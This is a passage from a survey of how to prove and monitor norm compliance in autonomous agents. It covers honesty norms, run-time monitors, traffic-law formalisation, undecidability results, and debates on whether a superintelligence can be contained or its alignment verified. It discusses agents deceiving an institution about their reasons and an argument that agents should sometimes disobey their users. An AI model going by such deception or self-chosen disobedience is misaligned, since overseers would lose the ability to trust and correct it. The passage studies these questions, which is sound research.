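4. Keep adding 1 to x until it is greater than 6.
5. Send the message "x > 6".

The program sends nothing in step 2, raises x from 5 to 7 and then sends the final message. A program knows the values of its own variables, so it knows the message is true. It has also kept its promise. If step 4 added 3 each time instead of 1, x would jump from 5 to 8. The final message would still be true, but the program would have broken its promise because x would never have equalled 7.

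Knowledge is a stricter standard than belief, because nobody can know something false. An agent with a faulty thermometer may sincerely report the wrong temperature, which satisfies a norm of sincerity but breaks Wooldridge's norm. Every message in his example concerns the program's own variables, so it avoids the hardest part of such a proof. To prove that an agent knows the temperature, a verifier would need a model of the environment in which the thermometer's readings match the actual temperature. The proof also requires the agent's code, so the other members of an open market still cannot carry it out themselves.

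Under Singh's proposal, an agent that sends *inform φ* publicly takes on three commitments: that φ is true, that it believes φ, and that it has reason to know φ. Others can check the first if φ is observable, such as whether the fish have arrived. They can challenge the second, for example if the agent contradicts itself at about the same time. But Singh concedes that they cannot safely determine whether an agent is sincere in an open system, and he relies on the other two commitments for building and checking protocols. A market that wants an enforceable norm of honesty should therefore require statements to be true, and accept that it will sometimes penalise honest mistakes.

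### Rules, principles and what auditors need

Some norms require more of an agent than others, even if they never mention its beliefs. Burgemeestre, Hulstijn and Tan (2009), in *Agent Architectures for Compliance*, distinguish rule-based norms, which assume only that agents can avoid violations, from principle-based norms, which assume that agents can reflect on the consequences of their actions. An auditor therefore needs different information to assess compliance with each kind.

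To check compliance with the rule "file the return by 31 March", an auditor needs only the date a company's tax return arrived. For the principle "take adequate care that your returns are correct", the auditor has to find out which errors the company foresaw and what it did to prevent them. Burgemeestre and colleagues tested their analysis on "horizontal monitoring", an approach to auditing companies that the Dutch tax and customs authority had recently introduced.

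A regulator who cannot see inside agents would do better to write rules about observable events, but an agent can obey every such rule and still defeat the rules' purpose. A bidder might keep every commitment it makes but say Yes whenever it expects a rival to do so, just to push up the price. The principle "do not manipulate the price" would cover this, but an observer would need to know why the agent said Yes. Owners could explain this only if their agents' architecture made the agents record the options they considered and their reasons for choosing among them.

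### Separating conduct from reasons

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a way to take reasons into account without opening up the agent. They assume that nobody knows its internal architecture, and they divide the institution's work into three stages. The first compares the observed conduct with the norms. The second classifies any violation, using the agent's own account and other evidence, and the third chooses a response:

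| Type of violation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | An agent did not know the norm existed | Usually a milder response, and clearer information about the norm |
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds to arrive sooner | Sanction, and an audit of the monitoring |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Sanction waived or reduced |
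| Civil disobedience | Activists publicly post banned images that help people to detect breast cancer | Sanction, and a record for those who review the norm |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off being able to afford the fines | Sanction, with no influence on reform |

The two taxis may drive identically, and the first stage records the same violation for both. The institution then considers whether the second taxi's justification is relevant, fits its account of events and is consistent with reliable evidence. If so, and the institution's policy allows it, the taxi pays no fine, but the violation stays on the record. If a justification fails these checks and no other type fits, the institution treats the case as direct disobedience.

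This separation works well for observed conduct, because the first stage never depends on what the agent says about its motives. An agent can more easily deceive the institution at the second stage, because the institution checks whether a justification holds up but not whether it was the agent's actual reason. A taxi that would have sped anyway could cite its passenger's emergency and avoid the fine. Slavkovik and colleagues also assume that agents can give reasons, which their architecture must support. They have not built or tested the system, and it gives agents no way to appeal a decision.

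More broadly, they challenge compliance by design itself. They hold that an intelligent agent should sometimes disobey, because people can write constraints for every situation only in small, controlled environments. In one of their examples, a user tells a robot guide dog to go forward because the pedestrian light is green, but the robot refuses because it has detected a car running the red light. A robot proved to always obey its user would have led the user into the car's path. The developers could instead build the exception into the norm, as the York group's rules allow, and prove compliance with the revised version. That is the better course for dangers they can foresee, but it doesn't help with unforeseen ones.

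### Proving the protocol in advance

Although nobody can prove in advance that unknown agents will comply, designers can prove properties of the protocol before any agent joins. Some of these results have the same form as the theorems about social laws. In the fish market, if everyone keeps their commitments, exactly one bidder says Yes and nobody has grounds for release, then that bidder receives the fish and the auctioneer receives the money. The proof uses only the meanings of the messages. It also shows that the protocol does not guarantee a sale, even if everyone complies, because nothing stops the auctioneer from changing the price forever.

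Designers can also prove which violations participants will be able to detect, without assuming that everyone keeps their commitments. Venkatraman and Singh inspected the message patterns, without looking at any agent's program, and established that creditors see the messages that matter. They also proved that an agent can correctly judge from its own record whether a norm was violated if the agent sees all the commitments that the norm mentions. A designer who wants bidders to be able to catch a cheating auctioneer could therefore require everyone to send every bid, sale and release to all participants. Each bidder could then check the auctioneer without help, though the bidders would lose their privacy.

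Owners can rewrite or retrain their agents without invalidating any of these proofs, as long as the agents still timestamp their messages honestly and use the required message patterns. The designers have to repeat the proofs if they change what a message means or who receives it.

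## Whether a proof about the model holds in the world

A valid compliance proof may not describe what an agent does in service. The agent's information may be wrong, its environment may behave in ways the model excludes, or the formulas may misstate the norms.

### False beliefs

Dennis and colleagues proved that a car accelerates only if it believes it is safe to do so. The car will still accelerate towards a pedestrian it has not detected, and how often that happens depends on its detector.

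Suppose a car always brakes if it believes a pedestrian is ahead. Its camera takes three images before it is too late to brake, one detection is enough, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 5 per cent of images. If the misses are independent, the detector misses all three images with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, or once in 8,000 encounters. A fleet that meets 10,000 pedestrians a day would fail to brake for one or two of them. But low sun or dark clothing may spoil all three images at once. If the detector always misses either all three images or none, the fleet would fail to brake in 5 per cent of encounters, or for 500 people a day. A model checker would give the same result in both cases, because the car still brakes whenever it believes a pedestrian is ahead.

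*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in a simulation. A robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, and the centre cell is forbidden unless a sign turns green. The robot has a camera image but not the cube's true position. A learned model predicts where each push will leave the cube, and a norm layer discards pushes predicted to end in a forbidden place. The robot complied in 64.7 per cent of 400 runs, nearly six times as often as without the layer. When the layer received the simulator's true values instead of learned estimates, compliance rose to 93 per cent.

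The average error was 3.1 centimetres, on cells about 13 centimetres wide. But in the worst 1 per cent of pushes the error was at least 19 centimetres, so the cube could end up more than a cell away from its predicted position. Adding a four-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7 per cent, though that margin is too small to cover the largest errors.

Verifiers can also include perception errors in the model. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) estimates from data how often an emergency-braking system detects an obstacle, and uses confidence intervals to make overestimating that rate unlikely. For a detector that found 990 of 1,000 obstacles, a verifier might assume a rate of about 98.2 per cent instead of 99. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate error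 model for each environmental condition, since a detector may do well in daylight and badly at dusk. It combines each error model with models of the controller and the vehicle's motion, so a checker can calculate the probability of reaching an error state.

Norm layers can use a similar idea. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction, which replaces a single estimate with a set of possible values that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A shield can then permit an action only if it would be safe for every value in the set.

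Each of these methods weakens the claim from every trace complying to violations being unlikely, if the agent operates in conditions like those in which engineers collected the data.

### Turning the environment model into a monitor

The Liverpool group shortens its checks by excluding inputs that it expects never to occur. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) propose writing these assumptions down once and generating two programs from them. One simulates the environment during the proof. The other is a run-time monitor that reports when the real environment departs from the assumptions.

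Their language has three kinds of assumption:

- **When:** the driver accelerates only when it is safe.
- **Before:** the driver accelerates at some point before the car reaches the speed limit.
- **Cause:** if a rover commands its mast to open, it then believes that the mast is open.

They tried the method on a cruise control and on a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity:

| Agent | Check without assumptions | Check with assumptions | Monitor's time per event |
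|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s | 0.5 ms |
| Mars rover | Ran out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 s | 0.68 ms |

To test the monitor, Ferrando and colleagues changed the cruise control so that it no longer overrode a driver who accelerated dangerously. The checker could still prove that the car would eventually brake or believe it was safe, but only by assuming that drivers never accelerate in unsafe conditions. In the simulator, a driver who broke this assumption could cause a crash, and the monitor reported the violation as soon as the driver accelerated. In the rover test, the researchers made the mast fail to open, and the monitor reported the failure at the rover's next action, when the expected belief had still not appeared. These tests show that the monitor can detect broken assumptions, but not how often assumptions fail in practice,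 because the researchers provoked both failures.

One of the assumptions about the cruise control is wrong, and this is clear even without testing. It says that the agent never reaches the speed limit before the driver has first used the accelerator, but a cruise control normally can reach the limit by itself. The faster check therefore skipped traces in which this happens. The monitor would raise an alarm on the first such drive, which makes it useful because people can easily overlook a mistake like this in a list of plausible assumptions.

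The monitor has three limitations. It reports a departure only after it has happened, so the agent needs a fallback, and the original proof doesn't cover what happens next. It also receives the agent's beliefs rather than the facts, so if the car wrongly believes the road is clear, and this belief fits the assumptions, the monitor detects nothing. Finally, like any monitor, it cannot disprove an assumption that something will eventually happen, such as that the delivery robot's dispatcher will grant a permit.

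*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses false beliefs by comparing estimated states with true ones. It builds a model of perception from sample runs, uses that model to prove a safety guarantee, and then validates the guarantee offline for the setting where the system will operate. This can expose errors that a monitor of beliefs would miss, but only if engineers have an independent way to determine the true states.

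### Duties that follow a breach

Perception errors make some violations likely even for an agent whose compliance has been proved, so it matters what the norms require after a violation. Obligations of this kind, called contrary-to-duty obligations, have troubled logicians since 1963, when the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published an example that *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) discusses. In the example, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, but he doesn't go. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them.

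In standard deontic logic, the first two sentences imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours, and the last two imply that he ought not to. A verifier who only has to classify traces can avoid the contradiction. Jones has broken one norm if he stays at home and says nothing, and two if he stays at home and says he is coming.

In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) argued that linear temporal logic, the kind used throughout these proofs, might be unsuitable for real norms. Other constraints on a system must simply hold, but people can violate an obligation, and may then be able to make up for it. His example is the fictional privacy act mentioned earlier, with these abbreviations:

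- A: a company collects personal data.
- B: it destroys the data unread.
- C: it has a court order.
- D: it collects medical data.

Governatori translated "forbidden" as "never happens" and "permitted" as "eventually happens". He also introduced an operator, ⊗, for a duty and its repair.

Suppose a company with no court order collects both kinds of data, then destroys the personal data. This trace satisfies all four of his formulas:

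| Formula | Intended meaning | Why the trace satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without an order, do not collect personal data, or else destroy them | The company destroys them |
| C → F A | An order permits collecting personal data | There is no order |
| G ¬A → G ¬D | If personal data are forbidden, so are medical data | The company did collect personal data, so the "if" part is false |
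| F A → F D | If personal data are permitted, so are medical data | The company collects both |

Yet the company had no right to collect the medical data. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed that this was illegal.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied with the three formulas mentioned earlier, which in slightly simplified form are:

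Fully compliant: G (C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D))

Weakly compliant: F (¬C ∧ A) ∧ G ((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G (¬C → ¬D)

Violating: F (¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

The company's trace is violating because it collects medical data without an order.

Governatori had conceded that he had shown only that one translation failed. But he thought writing formulas was useless once people had worked out which traces were legal, since a check against those traces would reveal nothing new. That objection would hold if the formulas came from the agent's own traces. Alechina and colleagues derived theirs from the act, so a checker can apply them to an agent whose behaviour nobody has examined.

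Governatori's argument does point to a drawback, though. Someone has to work out how the exceptions interact before writing the formulas, and the formulas no longer match the sections of the act. If a legislature also allowed companies to collect personal data with the person's consent, an author would have to replace C with "court order or consent" throughout. In a logic designed for exceptions, the author could add one rule for personal data, and the permission for medical data would follow.

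Under the weakly compliant formula, one act of destruction also makes up for any number of earlier breaches, and there is no deadline. Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would have a time limit. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) extends temporal logic with variables that record when events happen, so that each violation has its own deadline and repair.

A better logic cannot correct false facts. Waldner and colleagues used a logic with contrary-to-duty obligations, and one of their rules said that if the cube was in the forbidden cell, the robot had to push it out. The rule took effect 129 times, but in 68 of these cases (53 per cent) the cube was not in the cell, so the robot was repairing a breach that had not occurred.

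### What engineers had to decide about traffic law

Traffic rules are a good test of how faithfully formulas can represent norms, because they are public, detailed and backed by many court decisions. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated German rules for dual carriageways into temporal logic. They had to settle many questions that the traffic code leaves open:

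| Wording or term in the code | What they used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "Overtaking" | Passing another vehicle | A court ruling |
| A "substantially higher" speed when overtaking | 10 km/h faster | A ruling about trucks, which they extended to cars |
| Dense traffic | At least eight vehicles within 20 metres | Their own choice |
| Move back to the right "as soon as possible" | Do not move back before there is a safe gap | Their own relaxation of the rule |

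The last change turns a duty to return into a ban on returning too early, so a car that stays in the left lane forever would satisfy it. The duty to keep right would normally prevent this, but Esterle and colleagues left right of way and the formulas for choosing a lane to future work. They also excluded road signs, lane markings, indicators, poor visibility, pedestrians and cyclists.

The traffic code itself contains a conflict. When a lane ends, drivers must let cars merge alternately, but traffic on a motorway's main carriageway has right of way over cars joining it. The code doesn't make either rule an exception to the other. A checker can reveal such a conflict but can't determine which rule should take precedence.

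Esterle and colleagues then applied their formulas to recordings of human drivers. In the German recordings, drivers kept less than the required distance about 8 per cent of the time. In both the German and the Chinese recordings, roughly a quarter of lane changes left too little space for the car behind. Such figures can mean that drivers break the law or that the formula is stricter than the law. The researchers used the recordings to correct their definitions, and suggested that a violation rate near 100 per cent would probably mean the formula was wrong.

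Even "sufficient distance" has several reasonable translations. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, mention the German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour, which is 54 metres at 108 km/h. A formula based on stopping distances gives 30 metres at that speed if both cars brake equally hard and the car behind reacts one second late. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions made by a language model, assumes that the car ahead can brake harder. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the car behind at 6 m/s², the required distance becomes about 49 metres. A car that keeps a gap of 40 metres therefore complies under the second translation but not under the other two.

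*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) uses another formula for the UK Highway Code. It multiplies a basic stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle, so it requires no more distance for fog on an icy road than for the worse of the two alone.

These choices can matter as much as the agent's behaviour. Waldner and colleagues scored the same recorded runs under different readings of the ban on the centre cell. If the ban forbade any part of the cube from touching the cell at any time, the robot complied in 65.5 per cent of runs. If only the cube's centre counted, and only when the cube was at rest, the robot complied in 97.8 per cent.

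Language models can speed up translation but do not remove the need for these decisions. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested GPT-4.1 on twenty rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. One rule lets a properly stowed load stick out over the line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and doesn't endanger oncoming traffic. With the best of three methods, the model translated fifteen rules correctly. It used terms such as "safe distance" without specifying the distance, tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban, and did not consistently establish which rule takes priority. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but they cannot find a threshold that the law doesn't contain. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications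 in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that undefined terms are also useful because they keep the law flexible.

Engineers often handle conflicts by ranking the rules. *ScenicRules* (2026) ranks avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists first, then avoiding collisions with vehicles, and places staying on the correct side of the road lower down. A car may then cross the centre line to avoid a cyclist. The claim to prove changes from "the car breaks no rule" to "the car breaks a rule only to satisfy a more important one".

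### Whether the rule set is complete

A missing rule makes a proof easier and never makes it fail, because the checker has one fewer formula to test. The York group's checks find rules that conflict or repeat each other, but they cannot detect a missing rule, such as one about ambulances.

*Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) found that only one of the earlier formalisations it reviewed covered junctions. Researchers have since formalised more junction rules, but Manas and colleagues report that most work still covers only part of a traffic code. They call it daunting to encode even one country's full code and keep it up to date.

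Developers can look for gaps in the formulas by having lawyers trace each section of the code to a formula or to a stated reason for leaving it out. They can also replay recorded incidents to find conduct that a court would condemn but the formulas allow. Neither method proves that the formulas are complete, since an unusual situation may need a rule that nobody has considered.

### Where each view places its assumptions

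All four views depend on the same step from legal text to formal norms. They differ more in how they handle facts and the environment:

| Basis of the judgement | Facts it relies on | Assumptions about the environment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program | The agent's beliefs | Which inputs can occur, and in what order |
| A design model | Measures that the robot can always look up | The events and delays in the model |
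| A norm layer | Labels such as "family has arrived" | The possible effects of each action |
| Observed conduct | The record of messages | Messages arrive, and timestamps are honest |

The first three differ mostly in where they place their assumptions about the world. The Liverpool group states the link between beliefs and facts separately, whereas in a shield a wrong assumption about braking distance may be hidden among thousands of transitions. Judging observed conduct differs more fundamentally, because it doesn't require predicting the effects of the agent's actions.

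Each kind of assumption needs its own evidence. For perception, engineers need field data collected in the places and weather where the agent will work, with the true state known. For the environment, they can use a monitor's record to estimate an upper limit on how often assumptions fail. If the monitor detects no assumption failures in 3,000 hours, the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours with 95 per cent confidence, as long as conditions stay the same and the monitor can detect the failures that matter. For the norms, the best evidence is court decisions and review by lawyers. Engineers can use driving data to find a badly written formula, but not to determine what the law requires, because drivers often break it.

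An assurance case can bring this evidence together in a structured argument that divides a claim, such as "this car obeys traffic law", into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. Manas and colleagues describe a legal version, which argues that a vehicle breaks the law only in justifiable circumstances, and suggest that formal proofs and certified monitors could form part of it. An assurance case also helps developers see what they must redo after a change. If they replace the camera, they need new detection data but can usually keep the proof about the agent's choices. If they take the car to another country, they need new formulas, new proofs wherever the formulas differ, and new field data if the roads and signs look different.

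## What can be decided about an arbitrary agent

Even if an agent's sensors are accurate, its environment model is right and its formulas match the law, someone still has to show that the agent satisfies the formulas. No program can correctly decide, for every agent's code and every norm, whether the agent complies. This follows from a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936.

### From halting to trespassing

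Turing's theorem concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Suppose a program H could always answer correctly. A programmer could use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program B and does the following:

1. D uses H to find out whether B stops when B's input is its own text.
2. If H answers yes, D runs forever.
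3. If H answers no, D stops.

When D is given its own text as input, it runs forever if H outputs that D stops, and it stops if H outputs that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

A universal checker for norms would solve the halting problem. Take any program P and input x, and write this code for the delivery robot:

1. Wait at the depot and simulate P on x, one step at a time, without moving.
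2. If the simulation ends, drive into the restricted area without a permit.

The robot breaks the norm G (restricted → permit) if and only if P halts on x. A programmer can write this code without knowing whether P halts, so a universal checker applied to the robot would determine whether P halts on x, for every P and x. The same argument works for other norms. If the robot holds a parcel and delivers it only when the simulation ends, it meets its obligation to deliver if and only if P halts.

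A checker can detect any violation of the prohibition by running the robot's program until the trespass occurs. If the robot complies, however, the run never ends, and the checker may never learn that no trespass is coming. A checker that never passes a trespassing robot must therefore fail to pass some harmless ones, a limit reflected in the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026).

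### Rice's theorem

In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs compute:

*Let S be a set that contains some, but not all, of the functions that programs can compute. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes is in S.*

The theorem applies to an agent if we treat its program as a function from the inputs so far to the next action, and let S be the set of functions that always obey the norm. It then covers every norm except those that all programs obey or none do.

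Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, or about how a program reaches its result. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) gives the example of a program that writes a secret to memory, erases it and then produces the same output as a harmless program. Since both programs compute the same function, the theorem cannot settle whether a checker could detect such leaks. Fox suspects that no checker could, but leaves the question open. The robot argument supports this suspicion, because a program can simulate P in a coded form and write the secret only if P halts.

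However, some norms about resources are easy to check. A program can read at most 100 symbols of its input in 100 steps, so a checker can decide whether the program always finishes within 100 steps by trying finitely many cases.

### A railway switch and a superintelligence

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) turns the halting problem into a moral one. An engineer suspected of malice has written the software for a railway switch and hands over the source code. A robot guard must detain her if any input could make the software send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. One choice is clearly right, the guard has all the information, and nothing happens by chance. Yet no program for the guard can always find the right choice, because it would have to decide whether such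 an input exists for every possible program, which no algorithm can do.

In a harder version, the engineer promises that her software always finishes in time proportional to the length of its input. This rules out infinite loops but doesn't help the guard. The software could read an input of n symbols, simulate P for n steps, and misdirect the train only if P halts within those steps. Every run ends, but some input causes an accident if and only if P halts, because a long enough input allows enough steps.

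Englert and colleagues use this result to challenge promises that autonomous weapons will always act ethically. They also fear that a government could cite it to excuse a war crime as a provably unavoidable malfunction. That would be a bad excuse, because the theorem doesn't show that any particular weapon had to malfunction. They concede that the hard cases may be rare and contrived.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applies the same reduction to an AI far more intelligent than any human. The paper's program HaltHarm runs an arbitrary program and then harms people, so it does harm if and only if that program halts. The paper assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, and concludes that no procedure can always decide whether letting it act would be harmful. It argues that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those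 for train scheduling, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way.

However, it is easier to decide whether such a machine complies by design. If it will run any program it receives, including harmful ones, and nothing blocks its actions, it doesn't comply. Which inputs lead to harm is undecidable, but a norm layer doesn't need to know this in advance. It can let HaltHarm run indefinitely and block the harmful action if it ever comes. The layer must still recognise that action, and must not already have permitted steps that make harm unavoidable. Those conditions could be very hard to meet with a superintelligence, though not because of the halting problem.

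### Programs chosen because they have proofs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues soon after their paper appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers can also write code that is easier to verify and build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. CSER accepts that the consequences of a complex program may still be hard to predict in practice.

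This is a convincing answer for developers, who can discard a design they cannot verify and choose another. It also refutes stronger readings of Turing's theorem. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), for instance, takes the theorem to mean that computers are inherently unable to predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them. A program that prints one sentence and stops is a counterexample.

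Even so, a short program can be hard to analyse. An earlier version of the superintelligence paper, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), discusses Turing machines, a very simple model of a computer. Among machines with five working states and two symbols, the record holder for symbols written ran for 47,176,870 steps before it halted, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. This didn't require a general method for all Turing machines, but it took years, even though each program had only ten instructions.

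*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar lesson for AI and proposes starting with parts that have a proven property and combining them only through operations that preserve it. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation, so a finite stack of layers always finishes. Compliance is harder to preserve than finishing because two plans that work separately can fail together, as happened with the robot that had one plan for obstacles and another for paths.

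Melo and colleagues also propose a filter, a kind of norm layer, that checks each output and replaces a bad one with an approved default. The filter needs an output to check, so the model must halt. A language model in a loop might never halt, so they suggest stopping it after a fixed number of steps.

Guaranteed halting does not by itself make other properties decidable, including alignment with a stated standard, although Melo and colleagues claim that it does. The railway software always halts, yet no checker can always decide whether it is safe. Melo and colleagues' own example is decidable because its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, so a checker can try all 2^L of them. Halting is not necessary either, since the five-state delivery robot runs forever and a model checker can still verify it.

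### Three restrictions and their costs

Developers can make the question decidable by restricting the agent or by requiring a proof with it:

| Restriction | What a checker can always decide | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, finite set of states | Whether the agent satisfies a temporal formula | The agent cannot use unlimited memory |
| A language in which every program halts, with inputs of limited size | Whether any permitted input leads to a violation | Some useful programs cannot be written, and the agent must reject longer inputs |
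| A proof supplied with the program | Whether the proof is correct | The checker rejects compliant programs that lack a proof |

A finite-state delivery robot cannot manage an unlimited queue, but its engineers can cap the queue at, say, 50 parcels. Any real computer has finite memory and is therefore a finite-state machine. This fact alone has little practical use because, as Melo and colleagues note, one megabit of memory already allows about 2^1,000,000 states.

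Some programming languages guarantee halting. A commenter on *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source* points out that any program that passes the type checker in Coq, a language also used for proofs, will halt. The limit on inputs is still essential, because an engineer could write the railway software in such a language.

The third restriction leaves developers the most freedom. Englert and colleagues recommend that the law require makers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. Finding a proof may take years, but checking one is routine because each line must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. In the open markets described earlier, an agent's owner could find the proof and the market's operator could check it, provided that the owner disclosed the code and the operator could confirm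 that the agent was running it.

Some programs comply with their norms but cannot be proved compliant in a given proof system. Suppose a robot searches for a contradiction in the system and trespasses if it finds one. If the system is consistent, the robot never trespasses. But proving this within the system would amount to proving the system's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. A designer can avoid this problem by leaving out the search.

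Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that such restrictions don't make the alignment of a truly general AI verifiable. Replying to Melo and colleagues, the paper accepts that a checker can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, but shows that no single algorithm can do this for every finite hardware configuration. A manufacturer doesn't need such an algorithm, because it can state how much memory its product has and verify that version.

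The paper's more serious argument concerns agents that rewrite their own code. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee. But the theorem assumes a method of rewriting that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, so it doesn't apply to an agent that installs new code only after checking a proof that the code is safe. Such an agent can keep changing and remain compliant, as long as every rewrite preserves the proof check, but it must refuse good changes that it cannot prove safe.

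### How long an answer can take

A decidable question may still take too long to answer. Chess is finite, but Gumbau Mezquita puts the number of positions at about 10^44, far too many for any computer to examine one by one.

The difficulty of checking a temporal formula depends partly on its operators. *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL* (Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2008) cites a 1985 result by Sistla and Clarke that the problem is NP-complete with only F and G, and PSPACE-complete with U, or with X added to F and G. NP-complete problems, such as finding a useful social law, are hard in the worst case, though a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. For a verifier, the formula is the negation of the norm, and a solution is a trace that satisfies it. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. Bauland and colleagues found easier cases by also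 restricting connectives such as "and" and "not". These results describe how the work grows as formulas get longer. Most norms are short, so the size of the model usually matters more.

Norms can make checking hard even when an agent never repeats a step. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2021), in *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, classified the difficulty for business processes without loops. Their obligations may refer to single facts, such as "identity checked", or to formulas that combine several:

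| Obligations | Do all executions comply? | Does at least one comply? |
|---|---|---|
| One, unconditional, about single facts | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| One, conditional, about single facts | Polynomial time | Not known in 2021 |
| Several, about single facts | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| One or more, with formulas | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly confirm a violation once someone has found it, but no known method always finds one quickly. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues prove that a single unconditional formula is enough to cause this difficulty. They take any formula φ with n yes-or-no statements and build a process with n choices, each of which makes one statement true or false. The only obligation is that φ stays true throughout, so all executions comply if and only if φ is true for every combination of values. Testing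 that is a standard coNP-complete problem. With 20 statements, the process has 20 choices and 1,048,576 possible executions.

With several obligations about single facts, proving that every execution complies is easier than finding one that does, because a verifier can check each obligation separately instead of having to satisfy them all together. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020), in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*, give a fast method for proving that every execution complies. It looks for violations in single tasks, then combines the results into larger and larger blocks of the process. It does not allow loops, so it would not work for a robot that repeats its rounds.

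An agent's perceptions multiply in the same way as the choices in the process. If an agent has 20 independent yes-or-no perceptions, it may face 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations at any moment. The rubbish-collecting robots mentioned earlier give a rough idea of the time this takes. Spin explored about 5,000 states per second in that example, while AJPF needed about 1.4 seconds per state. If each combination produced just one state, those rates would give:

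| Perceptions | Combinations | At Spin's rate | At AJPF's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.2 seconds | 23 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.4 minutes | 17 days |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 2.4 days | 47 years |

Memory adds to the problem. If the agent also remembers its previous 20 perceptions, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion.

Engineers can reduce these numbers through the agent's architecture. Suppose they divide it into four components that each use five of the 20 perceptions. With assume-guarantee reasoning, as for the two rescue robots, a checker has only 4 × 32 = 128 combinations to try. The engineers must then keep the components separate, because if a later version of one component uses all 20 perceptions, the checker must again try every combination of them.

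## Agents that learn

Retraining can completely change a learned agent's behaviour without changing its code. In a neural network, the code mostly multiplies and adds, and the behaviour depends on the parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

Some developers freeze an agent's parameters after training. A frozen agent is a fixed program, so developers can in principle prove things about it, though it may be very hard to analyse. Other agents keep learning after deployment. Their behaviour then depends on what happens to them, so a proof made before deployment must either cover every behaviour they could learn or concern something that learning doesn't change.

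### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the current state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. The action also leads to a new state, often partly by chance. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest value, which is the expected sum of rewards

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

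The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 six steps from now is worth about 53. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent estimates the value of each action in each state and corrects these estimates from experience, without needing a model of its environment.

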